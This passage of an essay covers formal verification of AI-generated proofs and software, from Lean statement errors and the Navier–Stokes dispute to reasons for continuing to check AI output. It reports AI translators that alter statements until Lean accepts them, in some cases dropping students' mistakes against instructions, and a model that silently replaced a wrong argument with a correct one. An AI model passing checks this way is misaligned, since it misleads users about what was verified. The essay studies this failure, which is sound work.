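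A mistake that makes a theorem false is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck, but one that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds with the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) reaches a maximum in that set. One faulty Lean version leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty. That version is false, since an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. Another version has two phrases in the wrong order. The theorem should be that some point x exists where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y. The faulty version is that for every y, some x exists where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). Anyone can prove that by choosing x = y, and Lean will accept the proof.

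Authors can avoid both mistakes by using a statement that experts have already vetted. For its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that the statement it had proved matched the one in Mathlib.

### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Alpöge's proof also ends in a definition from Mathlib, which Sutherland reproduces on his verification page. It has five parts.

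| Clause | In words | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, | The zeta function's inputs are complex numbers |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if zeta is 0 at s, | The hypothesis concerns only the zeros |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on, | Those are zeros too, but their real part isn't ½ |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s isn't 1, | Zeta has no proper value at 1 |
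| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½ | This is the claim itself |

The third clause uses n + 1 because ℕ starts at 0, so n = 0 gives −2. Without this clause, the hypothesis would be false, with −2 as a counterexample. If the author had typed ℂ instead of ℕ by mistake, n could be any complex number, and every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n. The clause would then rule out every zero, and this version of the "Riemann hypothesis" could be proved in a few lines.

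The fourth clause concerns the zeta function's value at 1. Mathematicians leave the function undefined there because it grows without limit near 1. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib's version has a placeholder value at 1. If that value were 0, the statement without this clause would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. It isn't 0, so the clause is only a precaution. In the last clause, 1 / 2 means one half because the real part of s is a real number. With natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0.

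The reader still has to know that `riemannZeta` is in fact the Riemann zeta function. Its definition is elsewhere in Mathlib and is hard to follow, but she can check it indirectly. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Away from 1, only one function has both properties. Authors can test other definitions this way, by proving properties that only the intended object has.

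### When the statement takes thousands of lines

Many theorems concern objects that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. One is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of it. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

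He considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The main part of the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a typo turned one sporadic group into something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. However, a proof doesn't rule out a list that is too broad. If a mistake made one of the families include every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true.

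The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes even longer to state. A proposed Lean version relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and it has no proof, which could have given indirect evidence that the definitions are right. At 100 lines an hour, a reader would need 56 hours for the definitions in the classification and at least 100 for those in the Hodge conjecture. That is far less work than reading a proof of 17 million lines, but more than most mathematicians would do before citing a theorem.

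Sometimes the Lean code is about a different theorem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Lean code alone doesn't show that a paper's main theorem was checked.

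### Translators that fix mistakes

AI systems increasingly translate statements into Lean themselves, which is called autoformalisation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested how well eight systems, including one purpose-built agent, do this. The agent produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of its translations both compiled and kept the meaning. A language model judged whether the meaning was kept, and human review found that about four-fifths of the gap came from real translation errors. Access to Lean's error messages helped the agent most, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of it were judged to have changed the meaning. Newer models seem to do better. The judge rejected 54 translations by two of them, but a review found that only 4 of these were translation errors.

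More worryingly, some systems make most of their mistakes on the reasoning that needs checking. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning steps, altered them to make them wrong, and had eight systems translate both versions. One correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The altered version had 51 instead of 45. A translator called Kimina made x a real number in the correct step but a natural number in the wrong one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

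All four specially trained translators often turned wrong steps into provable ones, and the ones that were best at translating correct steps did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less often.

*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, kept the statement from compiling. The system revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the slip, despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes.

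Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, recount a much larger failure. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Another found that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved were exactly the ones already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

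### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even if the Lean statement is perfect, the Lean proof may not follow the proof that people read, which is Bastounis and colleagues' main concern. An AI system that translates a written proof typically revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the code still follows the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

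They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written proof was correct.

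Their main example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI released Lean code and a 166-page manuscript showing that it can. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the code at about 230,000 lines.

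One lemma in the manuscript takes a smooth function F and solves an equation to get another function, N⁻¹F. It then limits how sharply the solution can vary in terms of how sharply F varies. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions of this step differ:

$$\text{Manuscript: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The left side of each inequality measures the solution and its first m derivatives. The manuscript bounds these using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof needs m + 5, so its result is weaker. Both arguments add up contributions from a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The contribution at frequency k shrinks like 1/|k|³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/|k|⁴ with five. Such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so the manuscript's version of this step looks sound, although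 the Lean code doesn't check it.

In their second example, the Lean proof differs from the manuscript in both result and method. The manuscript bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region using only a measure of the velocity difference between two flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and the manuscript's inequality can't easily be recovered from it. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to describe each mismatch when asked, but Bastounis and colleagues found checking them by hand delicate and very slow.

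#### Three separate claims

None of this casts doubt on OpenAI's theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they state that they are not claiming the written proof is wrong. Much of the confusion about such results comes from treating three separate claims as one.

| Claim | How people can check it | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result |
|---|---|---|
| The formal theorem has a valid proof | Run kernels and an axiom audit | True |
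| It is the intended theorem | Read the statement and its definitions | It answers the official prize question, but not the one most experts had in mind |
| The written proof is correct | Referee it, or match it to the Lean proof step by step | The Lean code doesn't settle this |

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, for example, describes a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Bastounis and colleagues' two examples concern steps in the middle of the proof, so they are relevant to the third claim but not the second.

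People also disagree about the second claim, but Lean has little to do with it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the official problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000, has an option that allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses this option with a very contrived force, while most experts had been thinking about fluids without one. The mathematician Luis Silvestre accepts that the Clay problem is settled but said in September that "the most important problem is unsolved". Three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't work without such a force. A formal statement can therefore match the official wording exactly and still not address the question people wanted answered. In November Alpöge posted an AI-assisted proof of blow-up without the force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, though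 he had not yet released the proof's numerical part.

#### Does a mismatch matter?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Bastounis and colleagues directly, but others have addressed the issue. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also report that many of the written proofs in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. The simplest case for not worrying comes from the programmer Adam Langley (2026), who argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, the contents of the proof are irrelevant in theory and only its existence matters.

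Langley is right about the theorem itself. Someone who only wants to know whether a forced fluid can blow up can ignore the manuscript. But a mathematician who uses the inequality with m + 4 derivatives in her own work is relying on a result that Lean never checked, and should go through the argument herself. Authors could help by disclosing such gaps. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), for example, warns in a supplement that its Lean proof doesn't check the written proof, because the two differ at some steps.

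Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution, defines r as 1/(n + 1), and then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, it always has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so neither n nor r exists. Lean returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set, much as Mathlib has a placeholder for zeta at 1, so the translation makes r equal to 1 and compiles. No program can decide for every such equation whether n exists.

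That result applies to translators that must never make a mistake on any text. People can't meet that standard either, yet they translate ordinary papers well. Meta's textbooks are better evidence of how far current systems fall short.

### What does a verified program do?

A specification plays the same role for a program as a formal statement does for a proof. Suppose the baker buys a payroll program advertised as formally verified. The specification is that the payments to his staff add up to the amount that leaves his account. A program that pays nobody anything satisfies it, because both totals are 0. The proof is valid, but whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that each person is paid their hours times their hourly wage.

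Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out a second gap in *The proof is in the spec*. Many proofs about software are about a model of the program, and the model may be wrong. One research team asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a system that stores data across several machines, keeps the copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's method. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. When the team tested leading AI systems, the formal models those systems wrote scored nearly 100% for syntax but only around 46% for agreement with the real program.

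#### seL4

People have closed both gaps for some programs, but only with a great deal of work. One example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Tolmach and Klaus describe its machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to the developers' retrospective, which Langley cites, they spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the program.

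When the developers published the proof in 2009, they stated that it assumed the C compiler, assembly code, startup code, cache management and hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The hardware assumption matters in practice because processors can have flaws that no proof about C code could rule out. One example is Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, which let ordinary programs read protected memory on many processors. The 2009 specification also didn't cover how long operations take, which attackers can sometimes use to work out secrets.

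#### 123 libraries

Proofs like this have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the details. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the test program, compiled for RISC-V processors, doesn't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

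This is far more than testing can achieve. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, and a fuzz test that tried a billion a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Attackers often use memory errors to take over computers, so the absence of these errors is valuable.

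But the theorem is about the test program, and it covers the library only as far as the test program uses it. It doesn't apply to functions that the test never calls, to programs that run several threads at once, or to the versions compiled for the Intel and Arm processors in most computers and phones. It also doesn't require the output to be correct. An image library that turned every photograph black would pass as long as it never crashed. For one piece of software, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved that the code conforms to the published standard, which is closer to what users want.

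In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) notes that proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler, but still rely on a correct description of how the processor and Linux processes behave. Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified and the program that has them, instead of calling software "formally verified". When only a few specialists wrote such proofs, their reputations and peer review gave readers some assurance that the specifications weren't trivial. AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than anyone can review the specifications.

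Buyers can easily read too much into the label "verified". In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips" in SP1 Hypercube, a system that runs programs and produces evidence that they ran correctly. A bug later turned up. Gunton explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) that the verification had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

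## What do people gain from a proof that nobody understands?

A theorem can be correctly stated and validly proved without anyone knowing why it is true. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Nobody could check every map, because there are infinitely many. Appel and Haken showed that checking 1,834 configurations was enough, and they used a computer to do it. This took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check the proof without a computer. Some early critics also complained that it lacked structure and elegance, as *Proofs Versus Experiments* recounts.

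### Is a computer proof an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the four-color theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians normally accept a theorem because they, or colleagues they trust, can read through its proof and check it. Nobody can do that for the computer's part of this proof, so mathematicians also have to assume that carefully written programs give true results. People learn that from experience, much as they learn that a thermometer is accurate. *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quotes Tymoczko's conclusion that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning from experience.

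But mathematicians who work by hand also rely on things they know from experience. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof may use a lemma she remembers proving on page 3. If relying on a computer turns a proof into an experiment, relying on her memory should too, and then hardly any long proof would rest on reason alone.

Tyler Burge used this comparison with memory in 1998 to defend the opposite view. As *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he distinguishes two ways a belief can be warranted. A person has *justification* when she can cite good reasons for the belief, but she can have *entitlement* without being able to cite any. The mathematician is entitled to trust her memory without testing it first, unless something gives her cause for doubt. Her reason for accepting the lemma is the argument she remembers, not her memory of it.

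Burge treats Appel and Haken's program in the same way. Appel and Haken knew what procedure it followed, and it did what they would have done with enough time and patience. So they were entitled to believe its result unless they saw signs that it was malfunctioning. They had to test the program, but the tests are not a premise of the proof, just as a mathematician's eye test is not a premise of a proof she reads.

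Suppose Claude had simply announced that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Nobody can say what procedure the model follows, so it isn't carrying out reasoning that a person laid down for it, and Burge's argument doesn't apply. A good track record might still make the announcement believable, but the record would be empirical evidence of the kind Tymoczko described.

The Lean file matters because its readers can rely on the kernel instead of Claude. People chose the kernel's rules and could apply them by hand. Burge's argument therefore covers someone who runs the kernel, even though she can't follow the process that produced the proof or read the proof itself.

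Her entitlement lasts only until she has a reason for doubt, and the Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 gave her one. Since then, confidence in Lean has depended partly on bug fixes and on agreement between separately written checkers, both of which people know about from running software. Tymoczko's account fits this practice better than Burge's does. Most people didn't run a kernel themselves and learned from others that the proof had passed. But the disagreement matters less than it may seem, because both philosophers accept that people can know the four-colour theorem without understanding its proof.

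### What mathematicians want besides truth

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston attributes the argument over the four-colour theorem mainly to people's desire to understand a result they already believed. He compares this to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that the list isn't what she wanted. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

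A small example shows the difference. The sums of the first few odd numbers are 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which are all squares. The pattern continues forever, and the proof is very short. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one gives

$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2$$

Plenty of students can follow the algebraic proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and still wonder why it works. It helps to arrange dots in a square. To enlarge a 3-by-3 square to 4-by-4, you add an L-shaped border of 7 dots, and each later border needs two more dots than the one before. Someone who has seen this may try it with cubes. Starting with one block and repeatedly adding a layer around three faces of the cube gives 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, or 4³. The algebra proves the theorem about squares just as well, but the picture also suggests a theorem about cubes.

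Thurston had seen what happens when a field gets theorems without this kind of understanding. Early in his career he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up for readers who already shared his background. Within a couple of years, people were advising students to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought it still had good questions, but his papers were hard to get into, and other mathematicians wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

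Thurston worked differently when he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months and spent a lot of time explaining his way of thinking. Some parts of his main proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work on three-dimensional spaces, whose proof he never fully published, as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praise his essay but think it steers away from the need for a reliable written record. Alpöge's release has the opposite problem, since the record contains every step but readers can't extract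 the ideas. Thurston himself thought that careful proofs matter and that formal ones would become useful, so his essay is a poor argument against Lean.

### Is it a proof if nobody can explain it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. They say mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives a person reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, since she can, at least in principle, check the whole argument herself. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but people can discuss an intelligible proof and find what is wrong with it.

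Even some human proofs may not meet this standard. Fukui (2026) notes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the original classification of finite simple groups took up hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and that no referee read all of it. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody understood each article, so the understanding was spread among many people, as in Hardwig's physics collaboration. Nobody had yet written out the Riemann argument for human readers when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it.

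*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) instead uses David Hilbert's definition of "proof", under which only a formal proof counts. Alpöge's file meets that definition, but almost no journal article does. Nesterov compares this with software, since people readily call something a chess program even if nobody can explain why it plays so well.

The Riemann hypothesis is true whichever definition one prefers, so "empty triumph" is too harsh. De Toffoli and Duede have a better case if they mean that the file lacks much of what makes a proof valuable. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof can have epistemic value without being formally correct, and vice versa. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was found to be wrong eleven years later, but Appel and Haken's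 proof still built on his ideas.

#### Friedman's appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman wrote on Proofs and Prompts, a week before Alpöge's release, that he believes results that have passed Lean, but he calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to *know* that OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who wanted to accept nothing he could still doubt. Friedman thinks doubting is also how mathematicians come to understand things. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, a person tries to imagine a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, fails, and probably sees from the attempt why there can be at most two. Lean automates the sceptic's demand for a reason at every step, but a person who sees only the final verdict misses what she would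 have learned by doubting.

People who formalise their own arguments can still learn from doing so. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a paper claiming that no 3-by-3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and suggested putting the argument into Lean. At the last step, Fukui had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had no proof of it. He learned where his argument failed because he had to fill the gap himself, which a reader who downloads a finished proof doesn't have to do.

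Friedman's standard is too demanding as a definition of knowledge. Mathematicians routinely cite papers they haven't read in full, as Thurston observed, and by Friedman's standard they wouldn't know many of the results they use. "Authority" is also an odd word for what convinces someone who has run two checkers herself, though it better suits the rest of us, who only read that other people ran them. His standard makes more sense as advice to mathematicians on how to study a result they care about.

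#### What the truth alone is worth

Even people who never read the proof gain something from it. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof confirms them.

One such result concerns the generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number n is prime. In Eric Bach's later, more precise version, the test repeats a short calculation with each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², which means about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. If the generalised hypothesis is true, every n that isn't prime will fail at least once. Now that the hypothesis is proved, anyone can rely on this guarantee without understanding Alpöge's proof, just as the baker can rely on his calculator without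 understanding how it works.

The practical gain here is modest because programmers already had other good tests. Most mathematicians also believed the hypothesis beforehand, so the proof mainly removed a risk they had already accepted. Yates compares the hypothesis to a mountain outside the bedroom window that has disappeared overnight, and worries more about what mathematicians will do than about what is true. He writes that if AI systems can generate huge numbers of proofs, producing mathematics may stop being the bottleneck.

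### Tao on digesting proofs

Terence Tao had considered that possibility before the autumn's results, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time he finds a problem with it. That goal alone would reward wrong proofs, so people also need to verify the proofs. A verified proof may be unreadable, so someone has to explain it. Other mathematicians then need to digest the explanation, accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the result should enter the textbooks with the best proof available, which is rarely the first.

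These steps used to go together. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique, which other people then learned from her. Mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first with publications, prizes and jobs, and much of the rest would follow. Tao expects AI to separate these steps, because proofs will arrive faster than people can check, explain or absorb them. He calls the result "proof indigestion" and wants mathematicians to give less credit for generating proofs and more for explaining, refereeing and organising them.

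Asking a model for a more readable write-up may not be enough. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. Very polished prose can also make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A human author tends to leave signs of where she struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down.

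Tao's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete when no human can properly explain it, even if it has passed a formal check. Alpöge's release three months later failed this test by his own account, because he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

Taken literally, the rule would in this case have held back a theorem that hundreds of results depend on, along with the code that others needed to study it. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, count at least 89 preprints about the release within six days, and about 200 people who worked on tidying the code. A milder rule seems better, under which authors release checked code immediately but journals and prize committees reserve much of the credit for whoever explains it.

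The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that it would probably have attracted readers under any rule. Thurston's experience with foliations is a closer guide to what may happen to the less famous problems in OpenAI's October release. A mathematician has good reason to work on something else if the theorem already belongs to a company and she would gain very little by explaining it.

### Will these proofs stay unreadable?

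The four-colour theorem isn't an encouraging precedent. Other mathematicians found a simpler computer proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal one in 2005, as Fukui recounts. But in the half-century since 1976, nobody seems to have found a proof that people can check without a computer.

Some of this year's AI proofs became understandable much sooner. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones on certain problems. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. So people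 can understand the ideas in a proof even when nobody can follow the process that produced it.

#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann proof is much longer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Some of the proof's reputation comes from Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages, which he has since admitted was a joke.

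Much of the code also formalizes mathematics that was already known. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of which are established theories that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

The 76,000-line version that Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic posted five days later shows that most of the original's length was not needed to prove the theorem. It is also short enough for a person to read. At 100 lines an hour, reading it would take 760 hours, or 19 working weeks, compared with about 174,000 hours for the original. The shorter version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine, according to Jay, while the original needed 21 hours on a powerful one.

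Sernau's team appears to have done much more than cut the parts that the proof didn't need. Takamatsu and colleagues compared a version of the original that volunteers had tidied with one based on Sernau's longer, more readable edition. Deleting everything in the tidied version that the main theorems don't use would have removed only 2.8% of the lines in its definitions and lemmas. Only 47 of the new version's 26,018 definitions and lemmas match the old ones in name and statement, and nine of those had to match because they state the theorems.

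Nearly everything in the original was therefore used, but a different write-up could omit most of it. Takamatsu and colleagues caution that researchers can't tell by matching text how many of the old ideas survive in new wording. The result is partly bad news for readers, because the new version is a new text, and anyone who had spent five days studying the original couldn't simply continue from the same place.

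Shortening a proof also doesn't mean that anyone has understood it. According to the README for Sernau's version, the proof has passed only machine checks and "No mathematician has read it through". How Claude and the Anthropic staff divided the work isn't public, so we can't infer from the rewriting how much any person understood. Length is also a poor guide to readability. The one-line proof about odd numbers is shorter than any description of the dots, and the edition that Sernau's team made for human readers, with more explanation and a clearer structure, has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one.

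#### How far people have got

A better sign of understanding is whether people can explain the argument in their own terms, and they can already do this for part of it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the route in three stages. The first sets an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers, over ranges that extend as far as you like. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would push those sums past the limit, so no such zero can exist. The third uses a known symmetry, under which any nontrivial zero with real part below ½ would have a partner with real part above ½, so all nontrivial zeros must have real part exactly ½.

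The second and third stages use methods that number theorists know well. The difficulty is in the first, which links transformations called theta lifts in a chain that gets longer as the numbers get larger.

Human accounts of this part are incomplete. Michael Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for that bound.

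## Why keep checking a system that is usually right?

Number theorists can rely on the Lean code for a bound they can't yet derive because several separately written programs have checked it. Most AI answers get no such check, and checking becomes harder to justify as a system improves. Under the cost rule, the contract firm was right to stop reading drafts once only 1% of them contained a mistake. At least five arguments still support checking, though not all of them apply to every user or require a human checker.

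### Track records go out of date

A system has a track record only because someone compared its answers with the right ones. If everyone stops comparing, users go on trusting an old accuracy figure. If an update then made the firm's model worse, for example, the firm would still be relying on the figure from before the update.

A system's record can also mislead when the software stays the same but the users are different. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the share of examinations where doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, by 8.1 percentage points.

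Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested one system in routine work at three Norwegian clinics. Seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and in 39.5% with it. Six experienced doctors did not improve (28.3% before, 26.7% with it). The trials also counted smaller growths, which may explain part of the difference between their results and these. Still, a clinic full of experienced doctors that bought the software because of the trials would be relying on results from other users.

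But keeping a record current takes far less work than checking every answer. Suppose the firm's clerk, who finds 80% of mistakes, checks 100 of the year's 2,000 contracts at random and reports a problem if she finds three or more mistakes. If the error rate is still 1%, she has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If it has risen to 5%, she has a 77% chance of noticing the rise. Her checks cost £3,000, while the extra mistakes would cost the firm £80,000 a year.

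Users don't have to do this themselves either. One evaluator can keep a record for everyone by testing the system on questions with known answers. The baker should ask when someone last tested his chatbot, and on what, but an outdated record is no particular reason for him to reread page 31.

The evaluator does need a good answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

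### When everyone makes the same mistake

If 20 employers each rely on their own recruiter, an applicant misjudged by one can still try the others. Kim and colleagues simulated employers using language models instead, with each employer interviewing the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If the 20 employers had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. The models may have been right to reject some of these applicants.

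Multiple-choice questions make it easier to test whether models share errors. On questions with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues found that pairs drawn from 71 models did so about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of its 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

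Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of nine models is worth. The models came from seven families and judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges make mistakes whose average correlation is φ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

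At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

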